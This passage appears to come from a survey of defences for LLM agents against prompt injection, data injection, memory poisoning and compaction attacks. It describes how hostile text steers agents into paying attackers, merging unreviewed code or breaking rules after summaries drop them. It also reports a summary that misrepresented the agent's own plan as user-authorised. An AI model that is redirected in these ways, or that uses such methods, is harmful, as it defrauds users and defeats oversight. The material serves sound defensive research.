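The benchmark's developers then rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, including its prompts and its reasons for blocking each earlier attempt. Successful attacks rose from 12 to 19 (5.9%) out of 320. ARGUS was weakest against attacks in messages from other agents, where successes rose from one to six out of 40. Each rewritten attack ran only once, so the test does not show what an attacker could achieve by revising it repeatedly.

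One successful attack used a forged invoice. It contained the only account number available, so the evidence for the payment was consistent. No check of the text alone could have distinguished it from a genuine invoice with the same wording. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons with other records.

### Trusted tools that return strangers' text

All these attacks work with correct labels, but labels can also be wrong. A developer might label a tool "trusted" because a reliable company runs it, although strangers write part of what it returns. An email service, for example, sets the sender's address and the message number, but the sender chooses the subject and body.

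If the whole result has one label, either the body passes as reliable information because the label is "trusted", or the agent cannot use the sender's address in an action that requires trusted data because the label is "untrusted". FIDES avoids this by labelling each field separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for web pages in SPIDES, which carries labels from individual page elements through to checks on typing and clicking.

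Even when fields are labelled correctly, the model may give one of them more authority than it should. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform sets the ratings, but each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. A restaurant rated 3.9 uses its tags to claim an updated rating of 4.9, and the agent chooses it over a competitor rated 4.5. A model that reviews the order does not flag it, because it appears to match the request.

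Before the result enters the context, PIPES checks each field against a description of who controls it and what it may contain. In this case it removes the tag, because a restaurant has no authority to set its own rating. For emails and other open-ended text, the check also depends on why the agent requested the content.

In tests on six groups of tasks, PIPES reduced average attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and average utility did not fall. The attacker had up to ten attempts per case and saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, which made the test harder than a fixed set of attacks. However, a model still makes the decision, and Kariyappa and colleagues note that a false value can pass if it comes from the expected source and fits the field. For example, a platform rating inflated by fake reviews could get through.

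Missing labels have a similar effect to wrong ones if the program trusts unlabelled tools by default. The user's message is another weak point, because most systems label everything in it "trusted", including text pasted from elsewhere. A program could mark all pasted text as untrusted, but it would then block some actions that follow instructions the user pasted deliberately.

### Agent data injection

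A model can also mistake one field for another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates the format of a tool's results. For example, a stranger's comment on a GitHub issue might contain what looks like a second comment from a maintainer. The program correctly records one comment by one author, but the model reads it as two comments by different authors.

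Conventional software separates fields by exact punctuation, so developers can make planted punctuation harmless by marking it as ordinary text. This protects models much less, because they also respond to approximate imitations of that punctuation.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real products. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, it could pass off a stranger's command as a maintainer's fix, or make the agent merge code based on a review that never took place. It also made three agents that control a browser click the wrong button. The coding agents asked the user for approval, but their explanations repeated the same misreading. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

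Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any defence, or with none, but the new attacks did much better:

| Defence | Success of data injection |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (text classifier) | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (a model compares actions with the request) | 45.4% |
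| IsolateGPT (plans before acting) | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal checks | 23.1% |
| Progent (rules for tool calls) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict checks | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks, probably because they contain no suspicious instructions. The result for CaMeL's normal checks is due to a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from untrusted text, the software did not copy the text's label to the value, so the policy was not applied to it.

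The strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer, which may explain some of this loss. Random codes and Progent kept utility above 80%, but more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded.

A gate can avoid the misreading by checking the program's stored record instead of the model's description of it. For example, before running a command attributed to a maintainer, the gate could confirm that the command appears in a comment whose author field names a maintainer. Developers would need such a rule for each kind of action, and Choi and colleagues consider detailed policies laborious to write and maintain.

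### Attackers who know the defence

Out-of-band defences, which enforce rules outside the model, have rarely been tested against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of seven such systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, but reports attacks on only one, Progent.

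In Progent, a model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces them. The model can also relax the rules in response to tool results. An attacker who knew this tried to make the harmful action look like a harmless step that the user had already authorised.

The test covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups. Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These are averages over three runs:

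| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, possibly because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. It used a single handwritten template with no automated optimisation, so the result is weak evidence of how well a determined attacker would do. Progent also lowered utility under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, and describe the results as preliminary.

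They did not test an attack that uses only actions the policy permits. Tiffany and colleagues examined this possibility for Sapien without relying on the wording of any particular attack. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool any model that checked untrusted text, then looked for a sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model that wrote them. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues chose attack goals that use the same tools and data as the user's task. The policies ruled out only 64.6% of these 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. A real agent might refuse some of the remaining attacks, so these figures describe the policies' worst-case protection.

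On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text. Many changed the content of a file or message that the agent had permission to write. Fixed code can check where a file goes, but not whether a summary of interview feedback is accurate.

### What control over flows is worth

Supporters of these defences can reply that the defences are meant to control where information goes, not to ensure that the agent decides correctly. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only produce misleading text.

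This is a reasonable division of work, because developers can check rules about flows precisely but have no comparable method for checking judgement. Qu and colleagues think researchers should still define the stronger property. They draw a comparison with formal verification of software, where a definition of correctness is useful even if nobody can yet prove that large programs meet it.

For users, the value of the narrower promise varies by task:

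| Task | What correct labels and suitable rules can prevent | What a false document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sort public bug reports | Publication of the repository's secrets | Make a serious flaw look minor |
| Pay a new supplier's bill | Actions other than the payment | Supply the wrong account number |
| Recommend a laptop | A purchase the user did not approve | Change which laptop the user buys |
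| Summarise an inbox | Emails sent to outsiders | Mislead the user about what happened |

For the bug reports, the promise covers the worst outcome, a published password, which nobody can recall. A wrong severity rating does some harm, but a person can correct it. For the laptop and the inbox, the user mainly wants a sound judgement or an accurate account, and the promise covers neither.

Flow controls can stop a forged bill from causing other actions, but the user may still lose the amount on the bill by paying it. A spending limit would cap that loss without anyone having to decide whether the bill was genuine, though it would also hold up genuine bills above the limit.

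## Checks on what an agent writes to its memory

A label only helps if it lasts as long as the text it describes. FIDES keeps its labels for one run, but many agents save notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferences, facts about a project or steps that worked before. If an agent reads a hostile page and saves a note about it, the note can return weeks later in a session where the agent has read nothing else untrusted. That session starts out labelled as trusted, and the note looks like the agent's own recollection.

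Memory poisoning is security researchers' term for an attack that puts text into an agent's memory. The attacker has to do this only once and needs no further contact with the agent.

### One note, with and without its label

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent puts this in its own words and saves it. Untrusted content that loses its label in this way has been through laundering. Louck describes three routes:

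- **Summary:** the agent rewrites the text as its own note.
- **Echo:** a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
- **False agreement:** the attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it seems well supported.

The rule against laundering is that a stored item inherits the mark of the context that wrote it. If that context had the mark m_write, then:

label(note) = m_write

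When a later session with the mark m reads the note, its mark becomes m ⊔ m_write, as it would after any other read. The table follows Louck's note under a policy that lets the agent email outsiders only from a trusted context:

| Step | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the page | Context untrusted | Context untrusted |
| 2. It saves a note with the address | Note trusted, as the agent's own work | Note untrusted |
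| 3. The session ends | The mark disappears | The mark disappears, but the note keeps its label |
| 4. In a new session, the user asks about backups | Context trusted | Context trusted |
| 5. The agent retrieves the note | Context trusted | Context untrusted |
| 6. The agent proposes to email the customer list | Allowed | Blocked |

A confidentiality rule would stop this email in both cases if the customer list were labelled private, but it would not stop a payment to a false account number taken from a similar note.

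### How planted text becomes a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents come to store something:

- **Direct instruction:** text in the context tells the agent to remember something.
- **Standing policy:** the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- **Compaction:** the agent condenses its history into stored memory when the context fills up or the session ends.
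- **New skills:** the agent turns a completed task into a procedure that it can reuse.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. After each task, a judge model looked for the planted instruction in the agent's memory. A new session then tested whether the stored entry affected what the agent did. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES, another agent with long-term memory, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The "followed" columns below multiply the share of attacks that reached memory by the share of those that later worked:

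| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| A command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
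| An invented record of past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| An extra step in a new skill | – | – | 58.3% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw has no equivalent of HERMES's skill writing. HERMES also saves more freely than OpenClaw. It adds its stored memory to the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool.

How an agent loads its memory also affects label inheritance. If it loads all its memory at the start of each session, one untrusted note would make every later session untrusted. If it uses a search tool, the note would affect only the sessions that retrieve it. Even then, an agent that reads a stranger's page and writes its notes at the end of the session would label all of them untrusted, including a note about the user's preferences.

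The rates come from one model. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, the benchmark also put the hostile text directly in the prompt as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches such text itself may therefore behave differently.

Dash and colleagues also tried four existing injection defences. The most accurate, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a judge. It caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of attacks without them. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining the classifier PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of attacks without explicit signs from 18.3% to 46.7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

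One less obvious attack is a network guide that describes re-entering a password at a certain address as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. The guide reads like ordinary documentation and contains no command to the agent. Its only flaw is that the address belongs to an attacker, which the wording does not reveal.

### Where planted text stops

A low attack success rate does not show whether an agent kept hostile text out of its memory or stored it and later ignored it. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang separated these possibilities by putting a unique code, or canary, in each planted instruction. A program then looked for the code at four stages:

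1. **Exposed:** the code appears in a tool result.
2. **Persisted:** the agent writes it to memory.
3. **Relayed:** another agent reads it from memory.
4. **Executed:** it appears in an outgoing tool call.

The study has 950 runs, which include clean controls and tests of defences. In the main memory test, one agent summarised a poisoned web page into shared memory and another used the summary to send a report. Both agents ran on the same model, with no added defence:

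| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Whenever the code reached memory in this test, the second agent read and acted on it. The Claude models avoided the attack by leaving the instruction out of their summaries.

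Models may be less careful with notes that another model wrote. In a smaller test with PDF files, GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, and the attack succeeded in two of three runs. With Haiku as the writer and GPT-4o-mini as the reader, it failed in all three. Three runs are too few to establish a difference, and Wang treats the result as a hypothesis. If it holds, having a careful model write shared memory would protect the agents that read it, but using that model only as a reader would not.

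The attacks were all overt commands in one kind of task. A canary also cannot be used to trace a paraphrase that omits its code, so a summary could still repeat a false claim from the page undetected.

A keyword filter on memory writes stopped all 12 PDF attacks Wang tested it on, but none of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek in the web-page relay. Wang points out that such a filter misses text that was in memory before the session began. That explains failures in a different test, but not in the relay, where the agent itself wrote the text to memory.

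### Checking at the write, the read or the action

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, distinguishes memory defences by when they act:

| Time of the check | What the program can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The original message and its source | The program does not yet know how the agent will use the note |
| Read | The note and, if the program supplies it, the current question | The original message may no longer be available |
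| Action | The proposed action and the labels of the notes behind it | A false note can still affect the agent's answers |

A write-time check runs only once, so if it admits a bad note, every later session may retrieve that note. Checking again at read time can correct that mistake, but this check runs at every retrieval and could reject a good note each time.

Checking a note against its source is difficult even when no one is attacking. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, studied 391 notes that models had written from ordinary long conversations. Earlier messages supported 313 of them and did not support the other 78. Three models then acted as verifiers, deciding whether to admit each note. These are the shares of unsupported notes they admitted:

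| Verifier | With the note's cited passages | With more of the history | With more history and a check of each claim and relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Giving the verifiers more history mainly helped them keep valid notes whose citations were incomplete. It did not reliably help them reject bad notes, partly because a false note can combine true details. In one conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy and had supportive friends. The note said that she was actively building the academy and that her friends supported her in this, but the conversation established neither claim.

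Asking for more checks led some verifiers to make the opposite mistake and reject valid notes. Liu and Zhao had the verifiers confirm four additional true details of valid notes. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Models supplied most of the labels the study treats as correct, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of those labels.

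A verifier of this kind checks whether the agent's history supports a note, which is different from tracking the source with a security label. If a hostile page contains a false address and the agent copies it accurately, the verifier should accept the note because the history supports it. Only the label records that the address came from an untrusted source.

### What the checks cost on harmless tasks

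Bhowmik measured four simple memory defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. The agent answered 255 questions in each of three repetitions, always with the same model:

| Defence | Time | Content withheld | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for injections | Write | None | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Check of origin | Write | None | 0% | +0.8 points |
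| Model that looks for suspicious messages | Write | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% | +4.7 points |
| Model that judges retrieved notes | Read | 2.2% of retrieved notes | 3.0% | +0.6 points |
| All four | Both | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of notes | 4.5% | +4.7 points |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gain of 4.7 points is not evidence of a benefit. Blocking one message changes the notes the agent writes afterwards, and accuracy in one conversation moved by as much as 9 points even with a defence that blocked nothing.

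The read-time filter withheld at least one note for 14.9% of the questions. An audit of 50 of its decisions found that the notes' content justified only two. Another 26 removed a note relevant to the question, though only three of these turned a right answer into a wrong one. The filter received each note without the question or the original message, which may explain some of the mistakes.

An earlier version of the study reported that this filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the filtered and unfiltered agents on different models.

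The origin check's result is weak evidence of how the check would perform in real agents. The check blocks messages that do not come from the user, but the conversations did not record where messages came from, and the program treated every message as the user's. An agent that browses the web would trigger the check constantly. The study also did not test checks on actions, where a defence based on labels would do most of its blocking.

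### Authority fixed by origin

Louck's design, TMA-NM, sets the permitted uses of each memory when the program stores it. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, and the agent's own notes may inform an answer. Outside text may not support an action, and neither may anything the agent derives from it, however harmless the new wording looks. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, the program treats the tool's output as untrusted too, so outside text can't gain authority when a trusted tool repeats it.

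Some outside information has to become usable, so TMA-NM provides a way to raise its authority. Before an action with consequences, the program follows these steps:

1. It identifies the value that matters, such as a payee or an email address.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that suggest this value. If it finds none, it allows the action.
3. If it finds some, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. Two are enough by default.
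4. With fewer than two, it needs the user's approval, which applies once and only to that exact tool, value and amount.
5. Without approval, it blocks the action.

Two sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they do not draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and its bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two copies of a web page would not. In a small test, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources reduced the success rate to zero.

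Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other approaches on eight models:

| Defence | Direct poisoning succeeds | Laundered poisoning succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the note's content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which texts a note derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The flow-control row represents CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck's rule for it fails because it assumes that stored memory is clean. In the basic design by Costa and colleagues, data that a tool may change takes the label of the call, so a version that kept those labels between sessions could also catch the poisoned note.

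TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed. It did not automatically run any legitimate action that lacked this confirmation, so the user must approve each of those. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist in everyday use.

The protection also depends on correct labels for the channels through which text arrives. The steps above check only values, so a false note could still lead the agent to pay a known supplier too early, using an account number that came from the user. Step 2 would allow the payment because no untrusted memory contains that number. Louck also leaves out answers that a false memory merely biases.

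### A firewall that reads records instead of wording

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory firewall called PPMF. The model that writes a memory supplies only the text. The platform adds the source, trust level, change history and any user confirmation from its own records, so writing "the user confirmed this" in a note does not make the platform treat it as confirmed.

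For a claim that draws on several sources, the firewall applies the lowest authority among them, unless the platform has recorded a decision to raise it:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each supporting source)

It then compares this with the risk of the proposed action:

| Action | Lowest authority that permits it |
|---|---|
| Reading | An outside source |
| Opening a page or moving between pages | The user's own history |
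| Sending, buying, deleting or changing a password | The user's recorded confirmation |

To find which memories support an action, the program first looks for explicit memory identifiers. If there are none, it compares details such as web addresses, files and account names. If several memories match, the program judges the action by the least trusted one, so a confirmed memory about something else cannot authorise the action.

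The firewall is meant for cases where, for example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow, which a memory writer could wrongly record as the user's usual practice. In tests without a defence, notes by the small model Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorised actions in 93.3% of 30 constructed attacks. With PPMF the figure was zero, and all 12 harmless actions still ran. Stating the source in the note's text, without the firewall's check, was not enough. With two other small models, 96.7% and 100% of such attacks succeeded.

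The perfect scores are partly due to the test design. Every harmless high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that requires confirmation can separate them completely. The tests with faulty records are more informative. When 20% of the records were missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of harmless actions ran. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of actions had risk labels that were too low, 11.2% did.

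Xu and colleagues also show why developers should inspect stored notes as well as actions. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of one group of attacks led to the harmful action immediately, but in 99% of the notes, the model recorded outside text as the user's history or an established workflow. Those notes could still do harm in a later task, or if the developer switches to a model that follows them more readily.

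### PerMIT and ClawMMU

PerMIT, the memory design by Jiang and colleagues, goes further by hiding untrusted memories from the main model until someone confirms the exact text. When the main model requests a stored item, it receives the text if the item is trusted and only a reference if it isn't. A quarantined model can search the untrusted memory and return more references, or write a summary in a fixed form, but the summary is still treated as untrusted.

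Jiang and colleagues prove two properties for a single user and checked the proofs in Lean:

- **Actions:** every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value confirmed for that tool.
- **Reasoning:** if two runs have the same starting state, user input, random choices and displays, the main model behaves identically in both, whatever the hidden memories contain.

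Once a user confirms a value for a tool, the agent can use it with that tool again without asking. For example, if a user confirms an address for the email tool, the agent can later email that address for a different purpose. TMA-NM's single-use approvals would require the user to decide each time, which is safer but adds to approval fatigue.

PerMIT can also share confirmations between users. Each user counts only once per item, and after enough confirmations, others can use the item without checking it themselves. A qualifying rejection suspends this shared approval until later users have voted on the item. In tests with up to 90 agents and no people, no direct injection gained shared approval. Plausible false facts would be a harder test, since agents running on the same model may all accept the same one.

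Labels also have to survive a restart. An agent program may save its state as a checkpoint and restore it after a crash. If it restores the text without the labels, it will treat every poisoned note as clean. ClawMMU, an unimplemented design by Hu and colleagues, would keep the labels when a checkpoint is restored, so a restored note would still lack the authority to supply a payee.

### Remembering a useful address from an untrusted page

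Suppose a user finds a repair shop's website and asks the agent to remember the shop's email address. The page is untrusted, but the request is reasonable and the address is correct. A month later, the user might ask for the address, or ask the agent to email the shop:

| Design | The user asks for the address | The user asks the agent to email the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited mark alone | The agent answers, and its context becomes untrusted | Blocked until someone approves the email, if the policy requires a trusted context |
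| TMA-NM | The agent answers and can show the source | Needs two independent trusted sources or approval of this email |
| PPMF | The agent answers | Needs a recorded confirmation for this address |
| PerMIT | The program can display the address, which the agent holds as a reference | Needs confirmation of the address, which also covers later emails |
| ClawMMU | The agent can use the note, which keeps the page's low authority | Needs a source with enough authority for the recipient |

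Each design can store the address, but none treats the request to remember it as permission to use it for everything. This restriction is justified because a laundered note could contain the same words as a genuine one, namely that the user wanted the address remembered. The program can tell them apart only if it recorded what the user asked for and which address they saw at the time.

If the website had listed an attacker's address, a user who checked the address against the same page would confirm the wrong one. TMA-NM's search for two other sources could reveal the mistake, but a small repair shop may not appear in any trusted register. The user could instead call the shop and type in the address the shop gives them. All these designs would accept that address as the user's own input.

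## What happens to labels when a session is summarised

The record of who wrote a piece of text can be lost even if the agent never saves a note. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent program compacts a long session before the session reaches that limit. OpenAI's developer page *Compaction* gives an example in which this happens at 200,000 tokens.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) describes the basic methods:

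- **Truncation** removes the oldest steps and keeps the recent ones.
- **Tool-result clearing** removes old tool outputs but keeps the conversation around them.
- **Summarisation** replaces earlier history with a shorter text that a model writes.

Deleting messages leaves the labels on the remaining messages intact, but it rarely lowers the high-water mark. Once the agent has read a hostile page, its replies are untrusted too. Each new reply inherits that label from the replies still in the context, so the restriction remains after the page is deleted.

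The summariser reads the user's requests, the tool results, the agent's replies and any planted text, and replaces them with one new text. The labels were attached to the original pieces, so they no longer apply to anything in the context. If the summary gives an account number for the landlord, a reader may be unable to tell whether it came from the user or from a forged notice.

### Choosing a label for the summary

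Under the update rule, the summary gets the combined label of everything the summariser read. This is safe but keeps every restriction. Labelling the summary as trusted removes the restrictions along with the taint. Suppose the agent preparing a software release compacts its session after reading a stranger's bug report:

| Label on the summary | The maintainer asks for a new version number in a file | A planted request in the summary asks for a file change |
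|---|---|---|
| Full mark | Blocked, although it is harmless | Blocked |
| Trusted | Allowed | Allowed |

Labelling each sentence of the summary separately would avoid this choice, but it would require a reliable record of which messages influenced each one. The program could instead have a model summarise only the trusted messages. That summary would be trusted, but it would cover little beyond the user's own messages and what the agent did before its first untrusted read.

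Microsoft is considering labels that would weaken when a session is compacted. These labels need a rule for when weakening them is safe, and Microsoft's announcement gives none. Shortening a text does not make it safe, because an account number or a one-line instruction easily fits in a summary.

Passing the untrusted label from sources to their summary also covers attacks that exist only after compaction. Fei and colleagues mention one such attack, Relink, from *Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use* (Zesen Liu, Zhang and She, 2026). Relink plants fragments that are harmless until compaction joins them. An admission check might pass every fragment, but the summary would still inherit their untrusted label.

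### Summaries in the user's place

A program can also accidentally label a summary as trusted. If it labels text by role and trusts the user's messages, it will trust a summary stored as a user message.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, in live sessions with low token limits set to trigger compaction often. Each time, the program inserted the summary as the latest user message. Codex does this when it compacts locally, and eight other agent programs, including Gemini CLI and Cline, have code that does the same. OpenClaw's documentation describes a more careful way to hand a session to Codex, in which summaries stay quoted as earlier context, separate from the current request.

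This can cause problems even without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

### How Progent derives permissions

A summary in the user's place does most harm to defences that derive the agent's permissions from the user's request, as Progent does. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

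1. A model reads the request and writes a policy that permits only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The model proposes rules for the extra tools. A solver, which compares the two policies by formal logic, finds that the new one permits more, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
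4. A hostile email asks the agent to forward the inbox. No rule permits this, so the program blocks it. If the email fooled the model into proposing such a rule, that change would need approval too.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text output, and that hostile tool results may lead it to loosen its policy. The approval step guards against such loosening only if the approver refuses bad updates. Developers can also configure Progent to approve every update.

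Progent's own integrations derive the initial policy once per session. Fei and colleagues found that this works poorly in long sessions. The agent completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent derived a new policy for each request, so they used the per-request method in their experiments. The summary could not have affected a policy fixed at the start of the session.

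### From summary to permission

In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. When the session compacts, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy from the summary, and this policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

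To separate the effect of the summary's wording from that of its position, Fei and colleagues gave Progent different inputs for the same banking sessions. The user's next message only asked the agent to continue:

| What Progent reads as the request | Policy permits something new | Policy names the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| The next message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
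| The summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The next message, with the summary stored as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The same summary therefore had no effect on the policy when the program stored it as a tool result. When the small model GPT-4o-mini was both agent and summariser, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 without it.

### Why summarisers miss planted data

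Newer summarisers resist planted instructions much better because they almost always mark them as suspicious, and the mark affects what Progent permits. Some summaries written with products' own prompts kept the attacker's account or address. Progent's policy named that account or address for 7 of the 230 summaries that included a warning word and 349 of the 536 that didn't. In a separate test, adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries lowered the share of policies that named it from 61% to 39%.

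A summariser gets no such clue from a false account number in a notice that looks genuine. A better summariser would have the same limit as any filter that sees only text.

Fei and colleagues tested this even where the user had supplied the correct answer:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, contains a different account number.
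3. The session compacts.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

The table shows how often the new policy permitted a payment to the account in the notice:

| Content of the notice | From the summary, GPT-4o writes the policy | From the summary, GPT-5.5 writes the policy | From the user's own messages, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of account | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
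| Only a field with the account number | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| An instruction to the agent | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

For the two notices that contain only data, GPT-4o wrote policies that permitted the wrong account in 91% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 59%. Both models worked from the same summaries, so the model that writes the policy matters.

A permission does harm only if the agent uses it. When Fei and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as the agent under the policies from the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

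### What a summary leaves out

Removing the attacker's account from the summary does not always prevent the attack. Across 918 summaries that had dropped the attacker's account or address, no policy named it. But 78 of 410 banking policies still allowed the attacker's transfer because they permitted a payment without limiting the recipient. In tests with such policies, the agent completed the attack in 26 of 80 runs, each time after rereading the hostile text and finding the account there.

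Summaries can also drop rules that the user or an organisation has set. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on requests that broke a rule given earlier in the session, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule when the full context still contained it, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. Across tests with and without attacks, agents broke the rule in 38% of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the runs where the summary had kept it.

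The result depended mainly on which model wrote the summary. On a set of company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. An attacker can also plant an instruction for the summariser to omit a rule. A fixed version of this attack did no better on average than ordinary compaction, but an optimised version worked against every model.

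Carrying the rules through compaction unchanged brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which compaction preserved, showed no loss either. Keeping an action gate's rules in code also protects them, because the summariser never rewrites them.

### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues apply the same idea to the user's messages. Their witnessed-request gate gives the component that writes the policy only what the user said, while the agent continues to work from the summary. It uses message authentication codes (MACs), short codes that only the holder of a secret key can compute:

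1. When a user message arrives, the program gives it the next number i and computes a code, the "witness", from the session, the number, the source and the exact text.
2. At compaction, a trusted part of the program copies all m user messages unchanged, in order. It computes another code over the whole list, its length and the number of the compaction.
3. Before Progent derives a policy, the gate checks every code. It also checks that the messages run from 1 to m without gaps, and that m matches the number of messages the program has received.
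4. If everything matches, the gate passes the messages to the model that writes the policy. If anything fails, the policy is empty and the agent can make no tool calls.

Developers can also have the program witness the output of tools they trust, except for any field that contains text someone else wrote.

Each check stops an attack that would get past the others:

| Check left out | What an attacker could do |
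|---|---|
| Witness on each message | Add a forged message in the user's name |
| Order of the list | Put a copy of an earlier request in place of a later one |
| Number of messages | Leave out the latest message, such as a cancellation |

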